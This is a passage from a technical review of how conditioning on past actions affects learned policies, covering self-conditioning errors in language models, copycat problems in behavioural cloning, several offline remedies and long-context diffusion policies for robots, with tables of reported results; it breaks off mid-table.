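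A made-up example shows how the same mechanism could make errors multiply. Suppose 90% of the writers in the training text are careful and get 1% of their sums wrong, while the other 10% get half of theirs wrong. With no information about the writer, a model should assign a 5.9% probability to an error. After one wrong sum, the probability that the writer is careless is 0.05/0.059, or about 85%, so the probability of another error rises to about 43%. This is a good prediction if a human wrote the sum. If the model wrote it, the error isn't evidence of a careless writer, but sampling from this prediction still leads the model to make more mistakes.

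*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured an effect of this kind. Models were given a list that paired words with numbers. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the tasks.

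To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the previous total was wrong, so old errors did not automatically cause new ones. Accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of errors in the history rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Length alone also reduced accuracy for smaller models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

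Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of likely continuations, and their earlier reasoning is removed from the history, so they may work out each turn afresh. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because the checks introduced new mistakes. Keeping only the most recent turns in the input helped considerably.

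The experiment is good evidence that errors in the history cause further errors, because the researchers varied the errors while keeping the turn the same. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) singles it out for this reason, but notes that success on such an artificial task is not enough for real long tasks. Sinha and colleagues' only evidence on real long tasks came from reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, three tests of language-model agents, resembled self-conditioning.

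Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that models often don't need their own earlier replies. They took real conversations and either replaced all the model's past replies with one-sentence summaries or kept only the latest exchange. The next reply was often as good as with the full history. They also found that errors and quirks of style could spread from one reply to the next. Three of their four models were open reasoning models, so Qwen3's immunity when adding numbers may not extend to ordinary conversation.

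### How far the comparison with robots goes

Language models resemble these policies most closely when they are trained only to predict human text. That training is behavioural cloning, and when the model generates text, it conditions on its own output instead of a human writer's. A larger model that predicts text better is not necessarily less prone to this mistake. If reinforcement learning protects the reasoning models, that also fits the theory, because reinforcement learning trains a model on histories it produced itself.

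Unlike the bandit, the running-total task hides nothing relevant. The list of numbers and the last total are both in the input, so a perfect policy doesn't need to infer anything about the writer and can discard old turns without doing worse. In the bandit, a policy that discarded the history couldn't find the right arm. The failures also differ, since the off-policy learner repeats one action while a self-conditioning model makes a variety of new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues' results are consistent with the models inferring that the writer is careless, but they don't show that the models do this.

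Agents that use software tools are closer to robots, because their mistakes change what they observe next. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79% and 96% of runs on two tests of tool use, and that its recovery was limited. *PivotOPD* (2026) found that three models typically made a decisive mistake early and spent most of the remaining turns without recovering. Its remedy resembles DAgger. The student model acts, and after a decisive mistake, a teacher model gives a recovery action at each of the next few turns. Neither paper shows how much of the difficulty after an error comes from having the error in the text and how much comes from the situation it created.

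An agent's own past can also help it. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The paper suggests that agents reuse the earlier correction, although some types of error may be easier to fix. If they do reuse it, the bandit leaves out this use of history, because there an action reveals only which arm is correct.

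## Can a policy be trained to use history well from the same demonstrations?

DAgger can stop a policy from copying because it trains on the policy's own histories, but it needs an expert to label them. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed six methods that train only on the original recordings, without further expert labels or rollouts. Some hide the information that makes copying easy. Others give more weight to the current scene or to moments when the expert changes actions.

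### Hiding the past at random

To keep their network from relying on its own past motion, Bansal and colleagues erased the trail of past positions from a random half of the training examples. If h is the trail and x is everything else the network receives, the loss is the average of

−log π(aₜ | xₜ, m · hₜ)

where m is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Because the inputs were drawings, the researchers could hide up to eight seconds of the car's own motion and still show how other vehicles had moved.

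The finished system responded correctly in 20 simulated scenes with a stop sign and in 20 without one, and it also drove a real car. Every version they tested used this dropout, so we don't know how much the dropout contributed. They had also deleted recordings in which the car stood still for a long time, which removed many of the examples that reward copying.

A large enough network can detect whether the trail is present, so it could still achieve a low loss by learning to use the road when the trail is missing and copy when it is there. It would then copy throughout a rollout, where the trail is always present.

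Later tests of dropout gave mixed results. In 2020, Wen and colleagues applied it to the past observations of their six simulated bodies. Reward was lower than with plain cloning on five of them, falling from 820 to 406 on the half-cheetah. Those policies could infer velocities only by comparing two observations, so dropout also hid necessary information. In a 2022 test, the current observation included noisy velocities, and dropout raised the half-cheetah's reward from 639 to 1215.

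### Hiding whole objects

Ordinary dropout switches off scattered parts of a network's representation of an image, but the remaining parts may still reveal the object that the policy should ignore. OREO, the method introduced in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021), instead hides all parts of an object together.

1. Train a separate network to compress game images and redraw them, using a dictionary of 512 codes. Regions that look alike, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to receive the same or similar codes.
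2. For each training image, toss a coin for every code and blank out all regions with the codes that lose.
3. Train the policy to predict the expert's action from what is left.

The loss is −log π(aₜ | f(oₜ) ⊙ Mₜ), where f(oₜ) is the policy's representation of the image and the mask Mₜ zeroes out the hidden regions. A policy trained this way can't depend on any single object, because that object is missing half the time.

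Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the mean score rose from 73.2% with plain cloning to 105.6% with OREO. Ordinary dropout reached 79.0%, and hiding random square blocks reached 91.7%. The median score rose much less, from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the improvement. In Asterix and Breakout, OREO scored lower than plain cloning.

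These main results mostly test causal misidentification in general, because the policies received only one image at a time. With several images, the previous action appears as a shift in an object's position between frames. That shift has no region of its own to blank out, so it is less clear why the method should prevent the policy from copying the action. The paper reports that OREO also helps with several frames.

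### Erasing what the next action does not share

In 2020, Wen and colleagues proposed a method that removes the previous action from the policy's internal representation. An encoder E turns the history into a list of numbers eₜ, and a decoder F turns eₜ into an action. A third network D, the *adversary*, is trained to predict the previous action from eₜ, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

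Used alone, this would erase too much information. If a red light is in view, the driver is probably braking now and was probably braking a moment ago. The adversary could use the light to guess the previous action, so training would push the encoder to discard information about the light, which the policy needs.

Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the expert's next action, aₜ. If that action is braking, the red light adds little to the adversary's prediction of the previous action, so the encoder can keep the light. The adversary still benefits from information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide, so the encoder learns to discard it. For example, at the moment the driver sets off, the next action is throttle but the previous one was brake. In symbols, the encoder maximises H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ) instead of H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ), where the *entropy* H measures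 the remaining uncertainty about the previous action.

The full objective, averaged over the recordings, is

min over E, F, max over D: L(F(eₜ), aₜ) + λ · KL(eₜ) − α · L(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

L is the prediction error, and μₜ is the mean of eₜ, which the encoder makes slightly random. The middle term is an *information bottleneck*, which penalises the encoder for passing on any information by measuring how far the distribution of eₜ is from a standard normal distribution. The constants λ and α weight the two added terms.

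On the hopper, the adversary worked as intended. A network given eₜ and the next action predicted the previous action no better than one given the next action alone. The policy's held-out error was about ten times that of plain cloning (0.00948 against 0.00089), yet its average reward was higher, at 683 against 293, even without the bottleneck. The table shows the reward on all six bodies when the policy received two stacked observations.

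| Task | Plain cloning | Bottleneck only | Bottleneck and adversary without aₜ | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1750 | 2030 | 1629 | 2150 |
| Half-cheetah | 820 | 1260 | 795 | 1250 |
| Hopper | 293 | 473 | 322 | 1086 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 638 | 607 | 671 |
| Reaching arm | −64 | −70 | −55 | −54 |
| Walker | 592 | 962 | 1310 | 1296 |

Giving the adversary the next action made a large difference on the ant, the half-cheetah and the hopper, but not on the walker or the arm. The bottleneck alone did as well as the full method on the half-cheetah and nearly as well on the ant. Some of the improvement therefore comes from passing on less information of any kind, which weakens the evidence that copying the last action was the main problem.

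The method has not worked well with camera images. Wen and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the improvement with images was not yet significant. In their 2021 image tests, the adversary reduced the half-cheetah's reward from 615 to 270 and left the hopper's almost unchanged.

### Giving more weight to changes

In 2021, Wen and colleagues made changepoints, the decisions that past actions don't predict, count for more in training. For their driving experiments, the procedure was:

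1. Train a small network ψ to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone.
2. For each recorded decision, compute the error (ψ(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)².
3. Give the 10% of decisions with the largest errors a weight wₜ of 5, and the rest a weight of 1.
4. Train the policy on the weighted errors, Σₜ wₜ · error of π at step t.

The example of the driver who sets off at a green light shows how this changes the loss. Copying gets one of 100 decisions wrong and the policy that looks at the light gets three wrong, so copying has the lower ordinary loss.

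With the new weights, the moment of setting off and nine other decisions count five times each, for a total weight of 10 × 5 + 90 = 140. The copying policy's one mistake now gives it a weighted error of 5/140, or 3.6%. The other policy is equally likely to make a mistake on heavily and lightly weighted decisions, so its expected error is still 3%, and training now selects that policy.

| Weight on the top 10% | Error of copying | Error of reading the light |
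|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 3.0% |

Wen and colleagues found that very large weights made the policy neglect ordinary driving, and the car sometimes could not keep to its lane. They also warn that the method could amplify recording errors, because past actions don't predict those either.

Another side effect follows from the arithmetic. Suppose fog hides the light, and the driver sets off at 2% of the steps. If each start has a weight of 5 and each wait a weight of 1, the best prediction for a start becomes

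(5 × 0.02) / (5 × 0.02 + 0.98) = 9.3%

The policy would set off more than four times as readily as the driver did. It would be less likely to get stuck but more likely to run a red light.

In dense CARLA traffic, the weights raised the success rate of policies with past images from 33.0% to 43.4% when the policies also received the car's speed, which was only about the same as the single-image policy's 42.7%. Without the speed input, the weights raised success from 25.7% to 36.8% and reduced collisions per 100 runs from 61 to 45.

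The car also behaved less like one that copies. With the speed withheld, its action predictability ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.2, and its disagreement with the expert in its own rollouts fell from 0.40 to 0.16. The researchers could measure this disagreement because the expert was a program they could query for the action it would have taken.

They also tried three standard ways of choosing the weights: a general detector of changes in a sequence, extra weight for rare kinds of action, and extra weight for examples the policy itself got wrong. All three did worse than using no weights, so the benefit seems to come from finding the particular decisions where copying fails.

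With the speed withheld, the weighted policy had a lower *unweighted* error on the training data than the policy trained without weights (0.0167 against 0.0217). Ordinary training therefore missed a policy that drove better and predicted the recordings better. This suggests that copying is partly a failure of optimisation, as Spencer and colleagues argued about de Haan and colleagues' results. The networks apparently trained on absolute error, while this comparison uses squared error, which slightly weakens the evidence.

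### Starting from a guess based on the current frame

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, add a small network g that predicts the action from the current frame alone. The main network f receives this guess along with the full history. Both learn from the recordings, with the losses

Σₜ L(g(oₜ), aₜ) and Σₜ L(f(hₜ, ζₜ), aₜ), where ζₜ = g(oₜ)

and hₜ is the history. The small network can't copy the previous action because it never receives earlier frames. The main network can use the past to improve the guess, for example by judging the car's speed.

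The main network could still ignore the guess and copy the last action, so the argument is about which solution training finds. Early in training, neural networks behave much like linear functions of their inputs, and passing on a guess that is already nearly right is simpler than working out the last action from a stack of images. The paper calls this *priming*, since the guess acts as a better shortcut than copying.

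A small experiment shows how strongly an extra input can affect what a network learns. Wen and colleagues trained networks on points from the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x, with x between 0 and 1, where the curve 1.5x⁴ + 2x is almost the same. One network also received x⁵ as an input and another also received x⁴, and both fitted the training points equally well. For x between 1 and 2, the network given x⁵ continued the right curve, with a typical error of 0.24, while the one given x⁴ continued the wrong curve, with an error of 9.1.

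The same result illustrates the main risk. If a cyclist has just disappeared behind a van, a guess based on the current frame alone would be to drive on, and the main network has to learn from rare examples when to depart from it. The paper acknowledges that a poor choice of key input can make a policy worse.

In dense CARLA traffic without the car's speed, priming raised success from 34.1% to 49.3%. Runs that timed out, often with the car standing still, fell from 36 to 12 per 100. When the small network also received the full history, success was only 37.1%, so the improvement did not come just from having a second network. A simpler method, which trained one network on both single frames and full histories and averaged its two predictions, achieved half the improvement, reaching 41.7%.

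### Predicting the change in action

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) trains a memory network to predict the change in action, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁, from the history. The change is zero whether the driver keeps braking or keeps a steady throttle, so knowing which of the two is happening doesn't improve the prediction. The policy then receives the current image and the memory network's internal features mₜ. A *stop-gradient* prevents the policy's training from altering the memory network.

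They start from the aim that mₜ should say as much as possible about the next action beyond what the previous one says. If we know the previous action, then knowing the next action is the same as knowing the change, so

I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ, aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ)

where I is the information that mₜ and aₜ share once we know aₜ₋₁. The inequality holds because dropping a known quantity can only increase uncertainty. The recordings fix the first term on the right, so training only has to reduce H(rₜ | mₜ), which means predicting the change from the history.

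But this step again gives the network some reason to retain information about the previous action. At a green light, the driver should be on the throttle, so the change is large if they were braking and zero if they were already accelerating. The network needs information about the previous action to predict that change. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective isn't guaranteed to remove all such information. In their measurements, the features still contained some information about the previous action, though less than a plain clone's features did.

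In the same driving test, success rose from 34.1% to 52.0%, and in a town absent from the training data, from 15.3% to 25.7%. The explanation is less certain, because the policy still succeeded in 47.0% of runs in a control experiment where the memory network learned to predict the previous action, which the method is meant to exclude. The separate memory network and the stop-gradient may therefore matter more than the choice of what to predict. Removing the stop-gradient reduced success to 45.0%.

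In a further test, the researchers replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, so that a moving car appeared to be standing still. With this false history, the plain clone stopped in 41% of the moments when it had been driving on, the clone trained with heavier weights on changes in 23%, and Chuang and colleagues' policy in 16%.

### How the methods compare

Five of the methods have results from the same dense-traffic test, in which the policy receives seven images but no speed. Each success rate is an average over three networks, each tested on 100 routes.

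| Training method | Successes per 100 runs | Timeouts per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 11.1 |
| Plain cloning with history | 34.1 ± 7.5 | 36.1 |
| Dropout on past images | 35.6 ± 3.5 | 20.3 |
| Adversary | 31.2 ± 5.2 | 35.3 |
| Heavier weights on changes | 41.9 ± 6.2 | 24.8 |
| Priming | 49.3 ± 3.6 | 12.0 |
| Predicting the change | 52.0 ± 2.3 | – |
| DAgger, 150,000 labelled steps | 42.7 ± 5.7 | 23.0 |

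The difference between the top two is too small to rank them. Priming and predicting the change both clearly beat plain cloning. The benefit of heavier weights is less clear from this table alone, but they also improved results in the 2021 test.

These are not independent reproductions, because Wen is an author of the papers behind four of the methods (the adversary, the weights, priming and predicting the change), and the two 2022 papers list identical figures for the methods they both include. Most of the results also come from the same driving simulator and a few simulated bodies. On those bodies, the adversary helped again in 2022 when the policies received measurements instead of images.

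Park and colleagues found that ordinary dropout improved cloning on Atari and in CARLA. With 150 demonstrations, success on routes with one turn was 43% for plain cloning, 59% with dropout and 70% with OREO. Their dropout hid parts of a single image instead of past frames, so the result is better evidence for random hiding in general than for Bansal and colleagues' version.

It is unclear how widely robotics groups still used any of the six methods in 2025 and 2026. One prominent method from 2025, Torne and colleagues' past-token prediction, takes the opposite approach by training the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones.

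The settings for all of these methods are hard to choose. Held-out error cannot guide the choice, because a policy that copies can score well on it. In their 2021 paper, Wen and colleagues chose the weights by the policies' reward in rollouts, so tuning required running the policies even though training was fully offline. Success changed little when they set the weight to 4 or 6 instead of 5, so the exact value may not matter much. Park and colleagues found that validation accuracy did not track the score in Pong, and used the same default settings for every game.

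### No guarantee from recordings alone

Swamy and colleagues raise an objection to every method trained only on the expert's histories. If the expert acts on hidden context, the policy can't avoid early errors, because the first few observations don't reveal that context. Their theory doesn't guarantee that an offline policy will recover from these errors.

Even with reweighting or masking, the demonstrator still produced every history the policy trains on. In the example of the driver with an unrecorded target speed, every recorded decision to accelerate was made by a driver who knew the target. Giving that decision five times the weight does not turn it into an example of recovering from a wrong guess. Masking past actions removes some misleading evidence, but it can also remove useful evidence. In the slot-machine problem, a policy can't learn from a positive response if it doesn't know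 which arm it has just pulled.

The methods can be defended by their results in practice. Several made large improvements without new data, and on the driving test the best two did better than DAgger, which has a guarantee under suitable conditions. But that guarantee concerns the long run and implies little about performance after a limited number of labels. In the 2021 driving test, DAgger drove faster than the policy trained with heavier weights (18.5 against 14.9 km/h) and had more collisions (60 against 43 per 100 runs). On the half-cheetah with noisy velocities, DAgger scored higher than priming (1842 against 1448).

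The improvements also come from tasks to which the hardest part of the objection does not apply. In the driving tests, a single image mainly lacked the car's own speed, which a few past frames reveal almost at once, so the policy does not have to act on a guess for a hundred steps before it gets evidence. None of the six papers tests a target speed or an intention that the policy can discover only slowly through its own actions, so their results neither confirm nor refute Swamy and colleagues' claim about such problems.

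## What decides whether a longer history helps or hurts?

The offline methods of 2018 to 2022 mostly tried to stop policies from relying too much on their past actions. In 2025, Torne and colleagues reported what looked like the opposite fault in diffusion policies, a newer kind that many robotics groups now use. Given 16 steps of history, these policies relied less on their past actions than the demonstrators did, and they usually failed. Later studies disagree about how general this failure is, and they differ in data, networks, tasks and context lengths.

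### Diffusion policies

A *diffusion policy* produces actions by removing noise. It starts from a chunk of random numbers, which stands for perhaps 16 future actions, and a network cleans the chunk up over several rounds while taking the observations into account. To train the network, we add random noise ε to a recorded chunk a and have the network predict that noise. The loss is the average of

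‖ε − ε_θ(αₙ a + σₙ ε, o, n)‖²

where ε_θ is the network, o stands for the observations, and the noise level n sets the proportions αₙ and σₙ of recorded action and noise. Different random starts can lead to different actions, so the policy can pass a tree on the left in one run and on the right in another. A *regression policy*, which minimises the squared error of the action itself, would output the average. Most diffusion policies receive only one or two frames, and they often execute about eight of the predicted actions before looking again.

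### Past-token prediction

Torne and colleagues trained regression and diffusion policies on three robomimic tasks and measured the action predictability ratio. It was above 1 for the regression policies, which suggests copying. For the diffusion policies, it was roughly 10 to 100 times lower than for the demonstrators. The researchers concluded that diffusion policies fail to connect their next actions with their past ones.

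That conclusion is plausible, but the ratio alone doesn't establish it. A diffusion policy samples its actions at random, which makes them harder to predict however it uses its history. A robot's actions are also hard to predict when it jitters because it has reached an unfamiliar position. These policies failed in at least 83% of runs on each robomimic task, so the failures could partly explain the low ratio.

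Their remedy, *past-token prediction*, has the policy use the observations from steps t − k to t to predict the actions from step t − k onwards, including those it has already taken. To do this well, it has to infer from the images how the arm has been moving, and it can use the same information to choose the next action.

When they applied the extra task only to the part of the network that generates actions, the policy did as well as when they applied it to the whole network. They therefore split the training into three stages:

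1. Train a policy on two frames, including an image encoder that turns each picture into a list of numbers.
2. Freeze the encoder and store its output for every frame in the recordings.
3. Train a new action generator on long sequences of these stored outputs, with past-token prediction.

The third stage processes no images, so it needs much less compute. It matched the success rate of ordinary long-context training in a fifth of the time.

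Past-token prediction also provides a way to check candidate action chunks while the robot is running. The policy samples several chunks, each with reconstructed past actions and planned future ones. The actual past actions are known, so the robot executes the chunk whose reconstruction has the smallest total squared error. Sampling five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

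The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The Push-T task is to push a T-shaped block into a target position. In the block-return task, a two-armed robot moves a block to the centre and then puts it back where it came from. In the counting task, the robot must track how many times it has put a nut on a peg. Only the last two tasks were designed to require memory.

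| Task | Diffusion, 2 frames | Diffusion, 16 steps | Diffusion, 16 steps, past-token prediction | Regression, 2 frames | Regression, 16 steps | Regression, 16 steps, past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 | 40 |
| Nut | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 | 74 |
| Tool | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 | 41 |
| Hammer | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 | 63 |
| Block return | 28 | 20 | 98 | 43 | 100 | 99 |
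| Counting | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 | 90 |

Without past-token prediction, a longer history badly hurt diffusion policies on the three robomimic tasks and did not help even on the two tasks that need memory. With past-token prediction, a 16-step history outperformed a two-frame history on every task except Push-T. Adding the last 16 actions to the input did not fix a policy trained without past-token prediction, so the problem was not a lack of access to past actions.

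The policies in the regression columns had ratios above 1, the usual sign of copying, yet plain history raised their success on five of the six tasks. So something about the diffusion policies made a long history harmful here; it was not harmful in itself. As in the dense-traffic driving test, the ratio was a poor guide to whether history helps.

On four tasks with real robots, past-token prediction averaged 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Plain long-context policies scored close to zero on three of the four. Policies without history replaced the wrong mug or miscounted scoops, while plain long-context policies fumbled grasps and put objects down in the wrong place. If the main trouble with long history were deciding what to remember, we would expect the long-context policies to make mistakes like miscounting scoops instead.

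### Close to 200 policies

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether plain history is as harmful as commonly thought. They trained close to 200 diffusion policies on five simulated tasks, using a typical number of demonstrations for each task, half that number, and twice that number. Three of the tasks (lifting a cube, fitting a nut, and Push-T) can be done with one or two frames.

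The other two tasks require memory by design. In *push-and-return*, a block starts on the left or right of a table. The robot pushes it to the centre, moves its arm to a neutral position, and then pushes the block back to the side it came from. *Grasp-and-return* has the same structure, but the robot picks up a brick instead of pushing a block. When the arm is in the neutral position, the scene looks the same whichever side the object came from, so the policy has to remember the side.

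| Task | Demonstrations | Longest context | Effect of a longer context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 25, 50, 100 | 20 | No loss at any data size |
| Nut | 50, 100, 200 | 20 | Loss with 50, no significant loss with 200 |
| Push-T | 80, 160, 320 | 20 | Loss with 80, smaller with more data |
| Push-and-return | 24, 48, 96 | 80 | Loss with 24, gain with 48 and 96 |
| Grasp-and-return | 12, 24, 48 | 48 | Gain at every data size |

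With 24 demonstrations of push-and-return, a longer history made the policy worse, even though the task can't be done reliably without one. With 48 demonstrations, the longer history helped. In grasp-and-return, only 12 demonstrations were needed for it to help.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this difference to how much error each movement tolerates. A block can slip and turn while the robot pushes it, so small errors grow. A gripper can close off-centre and still pick up the brick. In the demonstrations, the gripper always touched the brick at its centre. The trained policies missed the centre by 1.2 to 1.4 cm on average and still succeeded.

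The table describes policies with one particular network, and the choice of network mattered a good deal. The study compared three:

- *U-Net with FiLM*, a common choice for diffusion policies, joins the encoded observations from all time steps into one long list. The network uses this list to scale and shift its internal values. The list grows with the context, and the policy grows with it, from about 89 million parameters at two steps to 235 million at 80.
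- *U-Net with cross-attention*, the network behind the table, keeps the time steps separate and learns how much weight to give each one. It has about 151 million parameters at any context length.
- *DiT* is a transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers. Torne and colleagues had used a smaller version.

The two U-Nets did about equally well with short contexts. With long contexts and little data, the cross-attention U-Net did better, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. With little data, it still did better when the two were the same size, so the number of parameters doesn't explain its advantage. The transformer largely failed, even though Agarwal and colleagues had added layers and made other changes to help it. More data didn't noticeably improve it. They suggest that earlier researchers blamed long histories for poor results that were partly due to a poor choice of network.

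The results were less stark in a real-robot test. The robot had to scoop marshmallows from one bowl into another exactly twice and then signal that it had finished. The second bowl already held an arbitrary number of marshmallows, so its contents did not reveal how many scoops the robot had made. With 100 demonstrations and a context of 92 steps, all three networks succeeded at a high and similar rate over 20 trials each. Earlier work on a version of this task had used 250 demonstrations and found that conditioning on history alone was not enough, but the robots and settings differed. Scooping into a full bowl of marshmallows is also another movement that does not require much precision.

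Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their simulated results. Each success rate comes from a single training run, tested 200 times, and they report the best of several saved versions. At success rates near 50%, chance in the tests alone can make two policies' results differ by almost ten percentage points, and differences between training runs add further variation. The broad trends across data sizes and tasks are more reliable than any one comparison.

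### Remembering the side but missing the block

A policy can fail a return task by not completing the movement or by choosing the wrong side. *Manipulation completion* is the share of runs in which the robot moves the block to the centre and then back to either side. *Contextual success* is the share of those completed runs in which it chose the correct side. If 80 of 100 runs return the block to either side, and 72 return it to the correct side, manipulation completion is 80%, contextual success is 72/80, or 90%, and overall success is 72%. A policy that guesses the side has a contextual success of about 50%.

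Long-context policies had high contextual success at every data size, even on push-and-return with 24 demonstrations, where most of them failed overall. These policies could no longer push the block reliably, but when they did, they usually returned it to the right place. This agrees with the fumbled grasps that Torne and colleagues saw on real robots.

Contextual success does not fully separate memory from manipulation skill. It leaves out every run in which the manipulation failed, so it doesn't measure what the policy remembered in those runs. Too little memory can also cause the manipulation to fail. On grasp-and-return, policies with four or eight steps of context often failed to return the brick to either side, however much data they had. A grasp looks the same on the way out and on the way back, so the policy kept switching between the two phases, and the resulting jitter led to collisions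 and failed grasps. Pushing does not have this problem, because the arm has to be on opposite sides of the block in the two phases.

Agarwal and colleagues compared saved versions of the U-Net that uses FiLM on the nut task, with 50 demonstrations. As they gave the policy more past images, its error fell on both the training data and held-out demonstrations, but the robot succeeded less often. Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern of lower error and worse performance in their driving networks in 2019. Agarwal and colleagues take it as a hint of distribution shift. The experiment doesn't show whether copying is involved, and they say that nobody has yet tested rigorously whether causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies.

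### Training on several context lengths

For tasks with few demonstrations, Agarwal and colleagues propose varying the context length. At each training step, they draw a length m and give the policy only the last m observations. Short contexts should teach the policy to manipulate objects without depending on a long history, and long ones should teach it to use memory.

The schedule that worked best with little data starts with the shortest context and gradually adds longer ones over the first half of training. In the second half, 80% of the steps use the full context and the rest use a random shorter one. The policy also predicts only a few past actions instead of the whole history. With the smaller datasets for Push-T, the nut task and push-and-return, these long-context policies did as well as the best short-context ones. Depending on the task, their success rate was 1.25 to 2 times that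 of the best policy trained with one fixed long context.

That is a modest standard on push-and-return, where a policy with four steps of context has little information for choosing a side. When there was enough data for plain history to work, a simpler schedule did better. It used the full context 80% of the time from the start and predicted all the past actions. The first schedule also did no harm with that much data, so it is the safer default when you don't know whether you have enough.

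### A second look at past-token prediction

All the plain long-context policies in this study already predicted their past actions, because the original diffusion policy code did so, but some still failed. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the past actions from the output, long-context success fell on the nut task and push-and-return at the typical data size, but changed little with half the data. They consider the benefit of past-token prediction alone unclear.

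They also varied whether the image encoder was frozen. Torne and colleagues had presented freezing as a way to save computation that did not affect success. In the new tests, freezing did improve success, and it seemed to work best together with past-token prediction, except on push-and-return. The check at test time made almost no difference. On the nut task, the policy succeeded 176 times out of 200 with the check and 175 without it, and on Push-T, 190 times with it and 188 without.

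These results don't overturn the original ones. Torne and colleagues froze the encoder in their policies both with and without past-token prediction, so freezing alone cannot explain the rise from 17% to 89% on the nut task. The retest also used the U-Net with cross-attention, which already performed fairly well with plain history and so had less room to improve. Past-token prediction may mainly correct a weakness of the transformer that Torne and colleagues used. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test on both networks with the same data.

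### Gated Memory Policy

In *Gated Memory Policy*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic about plain history. They tested diffusion policies with a transformer on robomimic's nut, hammer and tool tasks, and those given 120 steps of history did significantly worse than those given 16 steps or only the current observation. Adding past-token prediction to the 120-step policies did not solve the problem.

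Their own policy has a *gate*, a small network that decides from the current image and the robot's position whether to use memory at all. If μₜ is the gate's output, zₜ the policy's internal features and hₜ what it has retrieved from its history, the policy continues with

zₜ + μₜ hₜ

where μₜ is either 0 or 1. When the gate is off, the policy skips the history altogether, which also saves time.

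Training the gate together with the policy did not work well. More history nearly always lowers the training error, so the gate tended to stay on. A penalty for using memory could prevent this, but a penalty strong enough to help on tasks without memory hurt on tasks that needed it. Gao and colleagues therefore train the gate separately:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves. On the first half, train one policy that always uses its history and one that never does.
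2. Compare their prediction errors at each step of the second half. Label a step "memory needed" if the error without memory is more than ten times the error with it.
3. Train the gate to predict these labels from the current observation, then freeze it.
4. Train the final policy on all the demonstrations with this gate.

The labels depend on held-out error, which history can lower without making the policy act better. The high threshold partly guards against this. In the example that Gao and colleagues plot for the nut task, the two errors were similar throughout, so no step needed memory. On the robomimic tasks, the gate was almost always off, and the policy performed about as well as policies without history. This shows that the gate can detect when a task doesn't need memory, but not that the policy could have used 120 steps on those tasks without harm.

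The MemMimic tasks test memory. In one task, a robot lifts a cube out of one of four coloured bins, the colours are shuffled, and the robot must put the cube in the bin that now has the original bin's colour. A policy without history often held the cube in the air until time ran out, because it couldn't tell how long it had been waiting. With 16 steps of history, it started moving again but chose a bin at random. A plain diffusion policy with 120 steps of history succeeded every time, so long history did not always need special treatment, even in this study.

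Other MemMimic tasks require the robot to learn from its own attempts. In one, it pushes a cube of unknown friction towards a target six times, and the run succeeds only if the cube stops in the target area on each of the last three pushes. The gate was off 58% of the time in this task and 73% of the time in the colour task. Across MemMimic, the gated policy's success rate was on average 30.1% higher than the long-history baselines'.

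The gate is only partly responsible for these results. The policy also retrieves its history through a separate attention module and trains on past actions with added noise, so that it doesn't rely on a perfectly clean record. In the pushing task, it received 240 steps of history while the baselines received 120, because the baselines got worse with more. The gate also requires extra training, which on the pushing task took 15.6 hours of processor time on top of 31.2 for the final policy. Gao and colleagues advise training without a gate first and adding one only if the policy shows signs of overfitting.

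### Later tests

In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied context length on 23 simulated kitchen tasks, with 300 demonstrations of each, and trained two policies at each length. Their policy compresses each observation into one vector, and a transformer processes the sequence of vectors. Each step of context covers one cycle of observing and then executing several actions.

| Context | Held-out error | Success rate (%) |
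|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150, 0.148 | 46.8, 47.7 |
| 2 | 0.149, 0.148 | 46.9, 48.5 |
| 5 | 0.137, 0.140 | 51.5, 50.0 |
| 10 | 0.132, 0.133 | 48.1, 48.4 |

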